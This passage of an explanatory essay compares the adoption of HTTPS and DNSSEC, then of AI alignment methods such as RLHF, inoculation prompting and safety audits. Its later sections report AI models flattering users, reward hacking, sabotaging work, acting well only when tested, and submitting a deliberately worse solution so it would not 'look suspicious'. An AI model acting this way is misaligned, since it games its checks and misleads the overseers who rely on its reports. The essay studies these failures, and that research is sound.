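No legislature can set a deadline for all the world's websites, as Congress could for American railroads. But a few private companies have something like that power, because most people reach the web through their browsers. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a protective measure could in principle spread much faster online than brakes did on freight cars.

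HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, eventually spread widely, from less than half of page loads in 2015 to nearly all of them by about 2020. DNSSEC, which guards against forged answers about where a website is, is almost as old, but only about 7 percent of domain names have it.

### What each one prevents

Anyone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read or change a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS scrambles the page so that nobody in between can read it or change it without the browser noticing. The browser also checks the site's certificate, in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to the name in the address bar. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, a 2017 paper by Felt, Barnes and colleagues from Google, Mozilla and Cisco, points out that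 HTTPS protects only against attackers on the network; a fraudulent shop can use it too.

DNSSEC protects an earlier step, the lookup of the site's numeric address. Before connecting, the browser gets this address from the Domain Name System (DNS) through a resolver, a computer usually run by the user's internet provider or a company such as Google. An attacker who forges the answer can send the user to a different server.

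With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain name adds a cryptographic signature to its records, and the resolver checks the signature. A chain of signatures runs from the root of the domain name system through a domain such as .com to the individual name. The protection works only if the owner signs and the resolver checks, and different organizations usually make these two decisions.

### Two adoption curves

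Netscape introduced HTTPS around 1994, mainly to protect payments and passwords, according to *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues about the certificate authority of that name. Engineers published the first standard for DNSSEC, the system for signing domain name records, a few years later, but operators did not sign the root, where the chain of signatures starts, until 2010.

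*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the best long series on HTTPS, which comes from Google's Chrome browser. The main sources for DNSSEC are measurements by APNIC Labs, the research group of the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, and a post on APNIC's blog, *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The 2026 figures come from *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026), a blog post by the security company Qrator.

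| Year | Page loads over HTTPS | Users whose resolver checks DNSSEC | Domain names signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | no figure | no figure |
| 2018–2019 | 72–95% | about 15% | no figure |
| 2025 | about 95–99% | 36% | 7% |
| 2026 | over 95% | about 35% | no figure |

Qrator compares the 35 percent with the 95 percent, which makes DNSSEC look more widely used than it is. An encrypted page load requires both the website and the browser to support encryption, while the 35 percent covers only the checking of signatures, not the signing of names. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) estimates both using data from Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver. From July to September, 9.9 percent of lookups were for signed names, and only 0.57 percent were validated end to end.

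HTTPS also spread slowly. It took 21 years to reach 30 to 45 percent of page loads, whereas DNSSEC checking reached 36 percent of users 15 years after the DNS root was signed. The main puzzles are why HTTPS took off in the mid-2010s and why so few owners sign their domain names.

### Why websites put off encryption

Website operators did the work and paid the cost of setting up HTTPS, while much of the benefit went to visitors, who had to do nothing to keep their messages and passwords private. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name. Aas and colleagues cite research in which administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate. Administrators also had to repeat the work every year or so.

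Site operators often made mistakes with HTTPS that visitors could see. A 2013 study found that only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly set up, and that about 13 percent were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Operators let about a fifth of certificates expire before renewing them, which made browsers show visitors a warning. Adopting HTTPS therefore carried a risk of scaring off customers that a site could avoid by staying with HTTP.

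Some companies also profited from the difficulty. The security researcher Scott Helme writes that many hosting companies, which run websites for other people, had always sold HTTPS as a paid extra.

The company StartCom had offered free certificates for noncommercial use since 2011, so price was not the only problem. But StartCom charged customers to cancel a certificate, which became a serious drawback when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace theirs.

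### Free certificates, faster pages and a label

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server requests, installs and renews them automatically. They last only 90 days, partly to push operators to automate the process.

Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt's free certificates and its automation depended on each other. The organization, with 13 full-time staff, could issue hundreds of millions of certificates only if no human checked them, and a hosting company could request certificates for all its customers only if it didn't have to pay for each one. By January 2019, hosts that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for about a third of the names using Let's Encrypt, and many of those customers never made a decision about HTTPS.

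Automation also reduced the mistakes. Among the million most popular sites, 2.2 percent of those with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving an expired one, compared with 3.9 percent of all HTTPS sites.

While Let's Encrypt lowered the cost, two other changes gave site owners an immediate benefit. In 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, though it called this "a very lightweight signal." HTTP/2, a version of the web's basic protocol standardized in 2015, lets a browser fetch many files at once over a single connection. This can matter a great deal for a complicated page such as the *Washington Post*'s home page, for which Felt and colleagues counted 262 separate requests.

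The HTTP/2 standard does not require encryption, but the major browsers support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. Site owners who wanted its faster page loads therefore had to adopt encryption too, much as American farmers who wanted weed control often got drought tolerance in the same seed.

Some large sites reported better performance. According to Justia's notes from a 2017 Google conference, the news site CNET had worried that HTTPS would hurt its speed, search traffic and advertising rates, but all three went up. YouTube found that HTTPS improved viewing on most devices because it stopped networks from tampering with video, which eliminated many streaming errors. These success stories come from a company promoting HTTPS and one of its invited speakers, so they probably overstate what a typical site gained.

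The "Not secure" label made the lack of encryption visible to visitors. Unencrypted sites had looked normal until early 2017, when Chrome and Firefox began warning users who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In 2018 Chrome extended its label to all unencrypted pages. With the label in place, a site owner could lose a customer even if no attack ever took place.

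### How far the effects can be separated

These changes came within about four years of one another, and several more overlapped with them. Felt and colleagues trace the wider push for HTTPS to public revelations of surveillance and tampering on the network, after which many large sites switched. The revelations were a kind of informative event, since they exposed a harm that users could not see.

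The share of Chrome page loads that were encrypted was already growing in July 2014, 17 months before Let's Encrypt opened, so Let's Encrypt did not start the growth. The number of top websites that used HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017, before the new password warnings could have had much effect, although some site owners may have known that the warnings were coming.

ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that encrypted page loads rose from 39 to over 80 percent worldwide in Let's Encrypt's first four years. But its certificates accounted for only 0.44 percent of the encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version in March 2017, when most desktop browsing was already encrypted, and 3.7 percent in September 2019. Connections are not the same as page loads, but these shares are so small that Let's Encrypt's own certificates can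 hardly explain more than about a tenth of the rise.

Let's Encrypt might have helped indirectly by forcing its competitors to cut prices. Their list prices were the same or higher in 2019, however.

Let's Encrypt looks far more important when measured by websites than by page loads, because most browsing happens on a few big sites that could easily afford a certificate. Aas and colleagues found its certificates on 58 percent of the active encrypted domain names they could identify. They also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The share without HTTPS fell from 44 to 14 percent, a net gain of about 41,800 encrypted sites. About 30,200 of the sites used Let's Encrypt by the end. Even if all of them had been new to HTTPS, at least a quarter of the gain must have come through other suppliers.

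Free certificates probably increased HTTPS adoption mainly among small sites, while large sites adopted it for other reasons. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the effect of HTTP/2 or the search ranking boost, because each became available to all sites at once.

The American government provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. The White House ordered federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS, and 18F (2017), a government technology office, reports that the share of executive-branch sites supporting it rose from a clear minority to a clear majority. The agencies overtook the private sector, which had the same free certificates, browsers and search engines over the same period. This is fairly good evidence that the order itself had an effect.

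### From labels to roadblocks

The encrypted share of page loads had leveled off by about 2020. The remaining few percent matter more than they seem to, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page to interfere with. If 5 percent of page loads are unencrypted and a user opens 50 pages at random, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. If 1 percent are unencrypted, the chance is still 39 percent.

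Cost no longer explains why most of the remaining sites are unencrypted. The Chrome team contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic, and Thompson and colleagues report that for many of them the switch was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention." These companies seem similar to the Swedish drivers who favored seat belts but forgot to wear them. Others used HTTP only to forward visitors to an encrypted page, too briefly for anyone to see a label.

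In October 2026 Chrome began asking all its users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often overlooked the old label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

If Chrome had warned people about unencrypted sites in 2015, it would have interrupted them on more than half the pages they opened. In a trial of the new setting, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Chrome also does not warn people about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, or keep repeating the warning for an unencrypted site they visit regularly.

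A browser maker can also force a change much faster than Congress could. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, says that from March 15, 2027 Chrome intends to show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority using a type of key called ECDSA P-256. This is part of a move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Affected sites have 102 days to get a new certificate. Even owners who think an attack is unlikely have a reason to do so, because they will almost certainly lose visitors if they don't.

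### Why DNSSEC had no such help

Visitors see the same page whether or not a domain name is signed, and browsers don't label either kind. Most people could notice DNSSEC only when its check fails and the site won't load.

DNSSEC checks usually fail because of human error. To turn on DNSSEC, the owner of a domain name must get a record of the signing key into the registry above it, such as the one for .com. If that record is wrong, the site becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. It can stay unreachable even after the owner corrects the error, because resolvers keep old records for a while. APNIC reports that fear of such outages has kept cautious operators from enabling DNSSEC.

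Internet providers that check signatures run a similar risk. In October 2026 the root of the system switched to a new key. ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, had warned that if a resolver checked signatures but lacked the new key, all its name lookups would fail, cutting its users off from the internet. More than 95 percent of reporting resolvers were ready by July, and the change caused no known major outages.

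A few people had trouble when the root zone's key was changed, according to *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a report in Domain Brief, a German newsletter on domain names. One administrator said that some older mail servers could no longer find signed domains and that email had piled up. A provider that had never checked signatures could ignore the change.

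HTTPS once had much the same problem with mistakes, and automation mostly solved it. APNIC proposes copying Let's Encrypt: the owner would choose DNSSEC once, and software would handle the keys from then on. Registries for several countries, including Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, already run such systems. The registry for .com, which has 42 percent of all domain names, needs ICANN's approval before it can do the same.

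DNSSEC also has no company in Chrome's position. A large resolver could refuse to look up unsigned names, but 93 percent of names are unsigned, so its users would switch to another resolver.

### A threshold for adoption

Signing a domain name protects only users whose resolvers check the signature. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, treat this as a problem in which the benefit of adopting depends on how many others have adopted. A small example with invented numbers shows how adoption of a protocol can stall.

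Suppose 100 organizations each own domain names and run a resolver. Adopting DNSSEC is worth $1 a year to an organization for every other adopter. Ten enthusiasts will adopt it regardless. Adoption would cost another sixty organizations $30 a year each, and the last thirty $60 a year each.

After the ten enthusiasts adopt, the next organization would pay $30 for a benefit of $10, so it waits. Adoption stops at 10 percent, although if everyone adopted, each organization would get a benefit of $99 a year, more than even the highest cost of adopting.

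Now suppose a government pays 25 of the middle group to adopt. With 35 adopters, the rest of that group can get at least $35 for $30, so they join and bring the total to 70. The last 30 can then get at least $70 for $60. The government could then stop paying, and nobody would have a reason to quit.

Cutting everyone's cost by $25 would also work, as would bundling in something worth $25 a year, because the middle group would then face a net cost of only $5. But cutting costs by $15 would not increase adoption, since the next organization would still be paying $15 for a $10 benefit. A protocol can therefore become much easier to use without spreading any faster. APNIC describes roughly this pattern for DNSSEC, whose tools have improved enormously while adoption has kept rising as slowly as before.

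HTTPS largely avoided this problem. Browsers had supported it since the 1990s, and an established authority vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the start. A site got full protection even if no other site used HTTPS, whereas a railroad that put air brakes only on its own cars did not get their full benefit.

Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a system from 2012 that would let sites prove their identity through DNSSEC instead of an ordinary certificate. Neither browser makers nor sites had a reason to adopt DANE until the other did, and no major browser supported it in 2019.

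Browsers block or warn about material that an HTTPS page loads from unencrypted servers, and the *Washington Post*'s home page loaded material from 41 sources. Helme thought advertising was one of the biggest things holding sites back, because a publisher could not easily switch until its advertising suppliers had.

The threshold model doesn't fully explain DNSSEC's slow adoption either. In Pakistan the registry has signed .pk, but CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* describes an October 2026 scan of 158,561 names in which only one had a complete chain of signatures. Another 1,230 owners had signed their names, but the matching records in the registry were missing. Pakistan's registry may have signed too recently for owners to catch up. Ghana is a clearer case. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99 percent of measured users there have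 resolvers that can check signatures, yet the country's own domain, .gh, remains unsigned.

### Whether DNSSEC was worth less

A simpler explanation is that DNSSEC spread slowly because it offers less than HTTPS. If a forged DNS answer sends a bank's customer to an impostor, the impostor will normally have no valid certificate for the bank's name, so the browser will warn the customer. HTTPS therefore already stops much of the harm that DNSSEC would prevent on the web, and the benefit of adding DNSSEC shrank as HTTPS spread.

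Some internet providers, including ones in Norway and South Africa, are turning off DNSSEC signature checking, and the case for checking is unclear for some of them, according to APNIC (2025). The difficulty of getting started probably doesn't explain why a provider would abandon DNSSEC after paying to set it up.

But HTTPS doesn't make DNSSEC redundant. Before issuing a certificate, an authority such as Let's Encrypt usually checks over the network that the applicant controls the domain name. An attacker who can forge the DNS answers the authority receives may be able to get a genuine certificate for someone else's site. In 2019 Let's Encrypt was testing a partial defense that checked each name from several places on the internet at once. Email servers and other programs also depend on the DNS, and they don't have a browser to warn users.

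The large differences between registries also suggest that low value isn't the whole explanation. APNIC Labs cites reports in which the share of signed names ranges from zero to 60 percent, depending on the top-level domain. The threat from forged answers presumably varies much less. The registries that automated DNSSEC tend to be in countries with high rates of signing, but it isn't clear whether automation raised the rates or countries already keen on DNSSEC automated first.

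The .com registry may eventually offer a better test. Internet engineers published guidelines in 2026 for automating DNSSEC safely, partly to help win ICANN's approval. If difficulty has been the main obstacle, signing should rise quickly once .com can automate the process. Even a steep rise would not prove that domain owners value the protection, because hosting companies could turn it on for all their customers, as many did with certificates.

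## Alignment methods that also improve the product

Site owners had more reason to adopt HTTPS once it made their pages faster and spared them a warning label. AI developers had a similar incentive to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers saw it as a building block for controlling far more capable future systems, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Within about three years of its first big success in 2022, nearly all the leading developers were using it.

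An alignment method can spread quickly when users notice its benefit, but it is much less certain that the method also prevents harms they don't see.

### How RLHF works

A language model begins by learning to predict the next word of text from the internet, and a good predictor isn't necessarily a good assistant. Given some code and asked what one list in it was for, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do better. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

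1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked the answers. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts with no contractor involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

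In the usual version of the method, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If one scores two points higher, its chance is about 88 percent. Training fits the scores to the contractors' choices as closely as possible, so a mistake that contractors overlook doesn't lower an answer's score.

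The model can also learn the contractors' preferences. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the trained model hedged at length. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

### What the raters noticed

OpenAI called the trained models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. Other contractors, who had written none of the training data, preferred them about as often. The extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, not counting failed experiments.

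Alignment training at first made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. This kind of loss is called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. They warned that developers might not adopt a method that made their models much less capable, which is much the same concern a diffusion researcher would have.

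InstructGPT improved most on GPT-3 where users would notice. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, it made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It wrote about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no less without that request, and it was much more toxic when asked to be. It was also no less biased on standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm.

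For a developer, RLHF was more like ether than antisepsis, because anyone could see the improvement in the first answer and the company that paid for the training got a better product to sell.

### How fast RLHF spread

Researchers first used this kind of human feedback in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2019 were trying it on language models. OpenAI published the InstructGPT results in March 2022 and that November released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. By May 2023, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had published the principles it used to train its model Claude, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*. Anthropic was using a variant of RLHF in which an AI model does much of the judging.

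*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, a post from the company AE Studio in early 2025, reports that virtually all the major developers were using RLHF or this variant because competition required it, and not necessarily because they cared about alignment. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, made the same point late that year in his talk *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. He said that no law requires RLHF, but a developer without it would be at a disadvantage.

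This was fast, but there were few potential adopters. Perhaps a dozen companies train leading models, and their researchers read one another's papers and change employers often, so a new idea spreads much more easily among them than among Iowa farmers or hospital surgeons. RLHF also took about five years to get from its first demonstration to a successful language product, so its quick spread after ChatGPT was only the last stage of its adoption.

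The argument that alignment methods help sell products can also be circular. The AE Studio post lists ten recent methods to show that alignment can be a competitive advantage, but several of them mainly make models better at math or at using retrieved documents. If any method that makes a model more reliable counts as an alignment method, then alignment methods will sell simply because reliable products do. One reader of the post worried that companies could collect alignment subsidies for ordinary product work, and asked whether a government could tell the difference.

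### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

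OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but new models did not have to pass a test for it before release.

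The update reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. On May 2 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to hold back models over such problems even when user tests looked good.

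Gleave points out that researchers had already demonstrated sycophancy in controlled experiments in 2023, when models switched their answers to agree with the user's beliefs. OpenAI also had people studying users' emotional reliance on its models, but had not made their work part of the launch process. OpenAI knew about the problem and had the means to test for it, but acted only after an informative event.

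The event was unusually informative because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, flattery can show up in any conversation, and the company could withdraw the model within days. The response may also last longer than a household's response to a flood, because a launch test stays in place until somebody removes it, while flood insurance has to be renewed every year.

### A cheap fix for cheating

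A coding model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests sometimes writes one that only outputs the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns its reward without doing the job. Customers notice it, since the program fails as soon as they use it for real work.

Developers therefore had a commercial reason to reduce cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was prone to it. According to an Anthropic report quoted in a Lean community chat archive, two models released three months later cheated less often than Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 by 67 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 by 69 percent. Gleave's engineers still ran into cheating frequently at the end of the year.

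Cheating also has a less obvious danger. Gleave describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging work to make cheating easier for itself and other models later. A customer annoyed by a broken program would have no way of knowing about this.

Inoculation prompting is an attempt to stop cheating from spreading into other behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behavior, such as code that works only on the tests provided. The usual explanation is that cheating then counts as following instructions, so the training does less to teach the model to cheat without being asked. After training, the developer goes back to ordinary prompts.

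In all four settings that Wichers and colleagues tested, the models learned less of the bad behavior, with little loss of the intended ability. The prompts that most strongly brought out the behavior before training worked best, so developers have an easy way to choose among them. Another October 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, independently presents the same idea. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

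Inoculation prompting may partly hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with it or other common fixes can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains certain triggers.

### From finding to use

| Method | First shown | In use at a leading developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017, on games and simulated robots | 2022, OpenAI | about 5 years |
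| Launch tests for sycophancy | 2023, when experiments showed the problem | May 2025, OpenAI (being added) | about 2 years |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025, Anthropic | about 1 month |

RLHF took the longest to be adopted, even though its benefit was the easiest for users to see. Visible benefits may still speed adoption, since in 2017 there was no chatbot for RLHF to improve. But the delay suggests that the money and work a method requires matter too. RLHF needed contractors, a second model and a difficult training algorithm, while inoculation prompting needs only a few extra words in the training prompts. Anthropic also probably knew about inoculation prompting before the paper was published, because some of the researchers behind it worked there.

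A better test would be a method that costs little and users would never notice. Alignment pretraining may be one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch and included invented documents, about 1 percent of the training data, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When the models were asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent for situations the documents had not specifically covered.

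Average performance on seven common tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to start again. But the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a model that chooses the right option on a questionnaire may still behave badly. If the results hold for larger models, Tice and colleagues will have given developers a protection with small drawbacks but almost nothing to show customers. Even a 4-point loss could put off a company whose rivals publish scores on the same tests.

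### The case for competition

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has mostly led AI developers to take more care over safety, because the pressure to release new models has also given them strong reasons to build better tools for aligning those models. Many people worry that competition instead makes developers cut corners.

Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in 2025. One AI model tests another in long, realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behavior, and a third scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on." Hill-climbing means repeatedly making small changes and keeping the ones that improve the score. By Petri's measure, models from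 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became substantially better behaved during 2025, even as they became more capable.

A score of this kind removes one of the main obstacles to prevention, because engineers can see the same day whether a change helped, without waiting for an accident. Petri gives developers a number to watch instead of a vague worry, as the pulse oximeter did for anesthesiologists.

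Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, because each correction makes the next one easier. OpenAI's handling of the flattering update fits this well, since the company released a bad model, withdrew it within days and added a test. But this works only for mistakes that people can notice and undo, and alignment researchers worry most about irreversible ones.

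The scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether," although it competes for the same customers. The better scores might instead reflect the priorities of the people who run the other three companies.

Gleave presents competition more as a constraint than as a cause for optimism. Developers in several countries now train highly capable models, no international rules bind them, and criminals can choose the model with the weakest protections. So researchers should aim for methods good enough that every developer would want them even without rules requiring them. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it never lied about having finished a task.

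But Gleave adds that buyers can't see how models compare on honesty. Outside groups grade companies on safety, but a customer can't learn from a company-wide grade whether the company's model will admit to leaving a job half done. Until buyers can compare models on this, a developer gains little by making its model more honest. A shared public test would help, but developers would then have a reason to improve their scores on that test in particular.

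### Failures that an audit would miss

Audits can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. An audit of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching it. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with the model, the failure would happen about 5,000 times a week. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing difficult situations, as Petri does, and by testing more of them.

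More testing helps much less when a model behaves well because it is being tested. A reward-seeking model uses what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its answers, to work out what will score well. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) explains how this differs from reward hacking. A coding model might see that it could fake a passing result, reason that the grader would probably catch it, and do the job properly. The customer gets a good program, and an auditor sees nothing wrong. The model's reward-seeking would show only when it had reason to think the grader would miss the fake.

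*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a way to measure this. The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same task, in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish only by breaking the promise.

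They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both taken from reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents said about the grader. When they described a grader who likes honesty, the late version looked more honest than the early one, so someone who saw only those results would conclude that training had improved the model.

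The researchers also checked whether the late version of the model had simply become better at following whatever it read. They wrote documents about trivial coding style preferences, such as whether to use double quotes, and varied who held each preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers as training went on. The model's choices changed comparatively little when the documents described disagreements that didn't involve the grader.

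These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released product would behave. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), written by a participant in an AI safety course, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo's developers may have used less reinforcement learning or a different kind, or the effect may be limited to a few models.

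The experiment also concerned training for capability, not RLHF. But in RLHF a reward model grades every answer, and there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't learn to aim for high scores from that grader too. Commercial success would not reveal whether it had, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can produce identical work as long as the grader rewards what the developer and the customer both want.

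Testing directly for reward-seeking isn't easy either. Højmark and colleagues describe cases where models recognized the test and sided with users because they reasoned that a grader would want that. They also cite an Anthropic report on a model that obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." An automated auditor might well have marked that solution as honest work.

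A related study, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, set up four artificial environments where models could learn hidden shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, a shortcut became more common while the models' ordinary performance scores held steady or rose, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

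Two of Anthropic's alignment leaders, looking at much the same models, draw different conclusions from the progress so far. Leike has written that alignment "increasingly looks solvable." Evan Hubinger thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). The two views are compatible, because good behavior today is only weak evidence about what a model would do if nobody could check its work.

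### Why varied training may not help

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks, until following that lesson no longer earns reward. This should work on a model that has learned, for example, to trust every long answer. It may fail on a reward-seeking model, because trying to work out what the grader will reward increases its reward on every task.

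In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a way to study the problem mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model of such training, in which reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when tasks are more varied. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts very rare.

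A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit specific to that task or through the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. At the start, the general habit is 1,000 times less common. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a rewarded habit by 1.1, and there are 100 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task.

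With one kind of task, both habits get 100 rounds, and the general habit stays 1,000 times less common than the specific one. With ten kinds, each specific habit gets 10 rounds, while the general habit gets 100. The 90 extra rounds increase the general habit's frequency relative to each specific habit by a factor of 1.1^90, or about 5,300, so it ends up about five times as common as each of them.

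These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both habits always earn full marks. The general habit would develop more slowly if the model often misjudged the grader. Still, the calculation shows how a developer could favor reward-seeking without making any obvious mistake. Companies have good commercial reasons to train on many kinds of task, since customers want a model that can do varied work.

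## Safeguards against rare catastrophes at AI companies

RLHF gave developers a better chatbot to sell, but a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon doesn't improve the product for most customers. If the safeguard works, no attack happens, and in most years no attack would have happened without it. AI companies have still been quick to publish policies for preventing such catastrophes, but they have mostly left the details vague, and several have weakened their most demanding promise, to pause development if they could not make it safe.

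### Waiting for accidents

Suppose that a developer without a certain safeguard has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and that a developer with it has a 0.5 percent chance. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and at most a 5 percent chance of finding one where there is none. By the formula used earlier for the pulse oximeter, each group of developers would need

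*n* = 7.85 (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

company-years of records, where a company-year is one company operating for one year. With six developers in each group, this would take nearly 800 years.

A few accident-free years are hardly more informative. If twelve developers each ran a 1 percent annual risk of an accident, they would have a 55 percent chance (0.99^60) of getting through five years without one. At 0.5 percent, the chance would be 74 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher rate about a 43 percent chance of being correct after five such years.

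These figures assume that accidents are independent and that the technology does not change. In practice, developers copy one another's methods, so their models may share a flaw, and they replace those models often.

Anesthesiologists had the same problem with rare deaths, so they monitored low oxygen, which was far more common. AI companies can likewise count failures in testing. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why AI companies may be unable to learn gradually from accidents the way older dangerous industries did. Some harms could be irreversible or worldwide, and models may become dangerous before anyone has built adequate safeguards. A capable model might also hide its abilities during a test, which would make it look safer than it is.

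### Warnings from outside testers

AI developers do most of the testing of their models themselves. They usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. There were few outside testers, the same ones appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to test.

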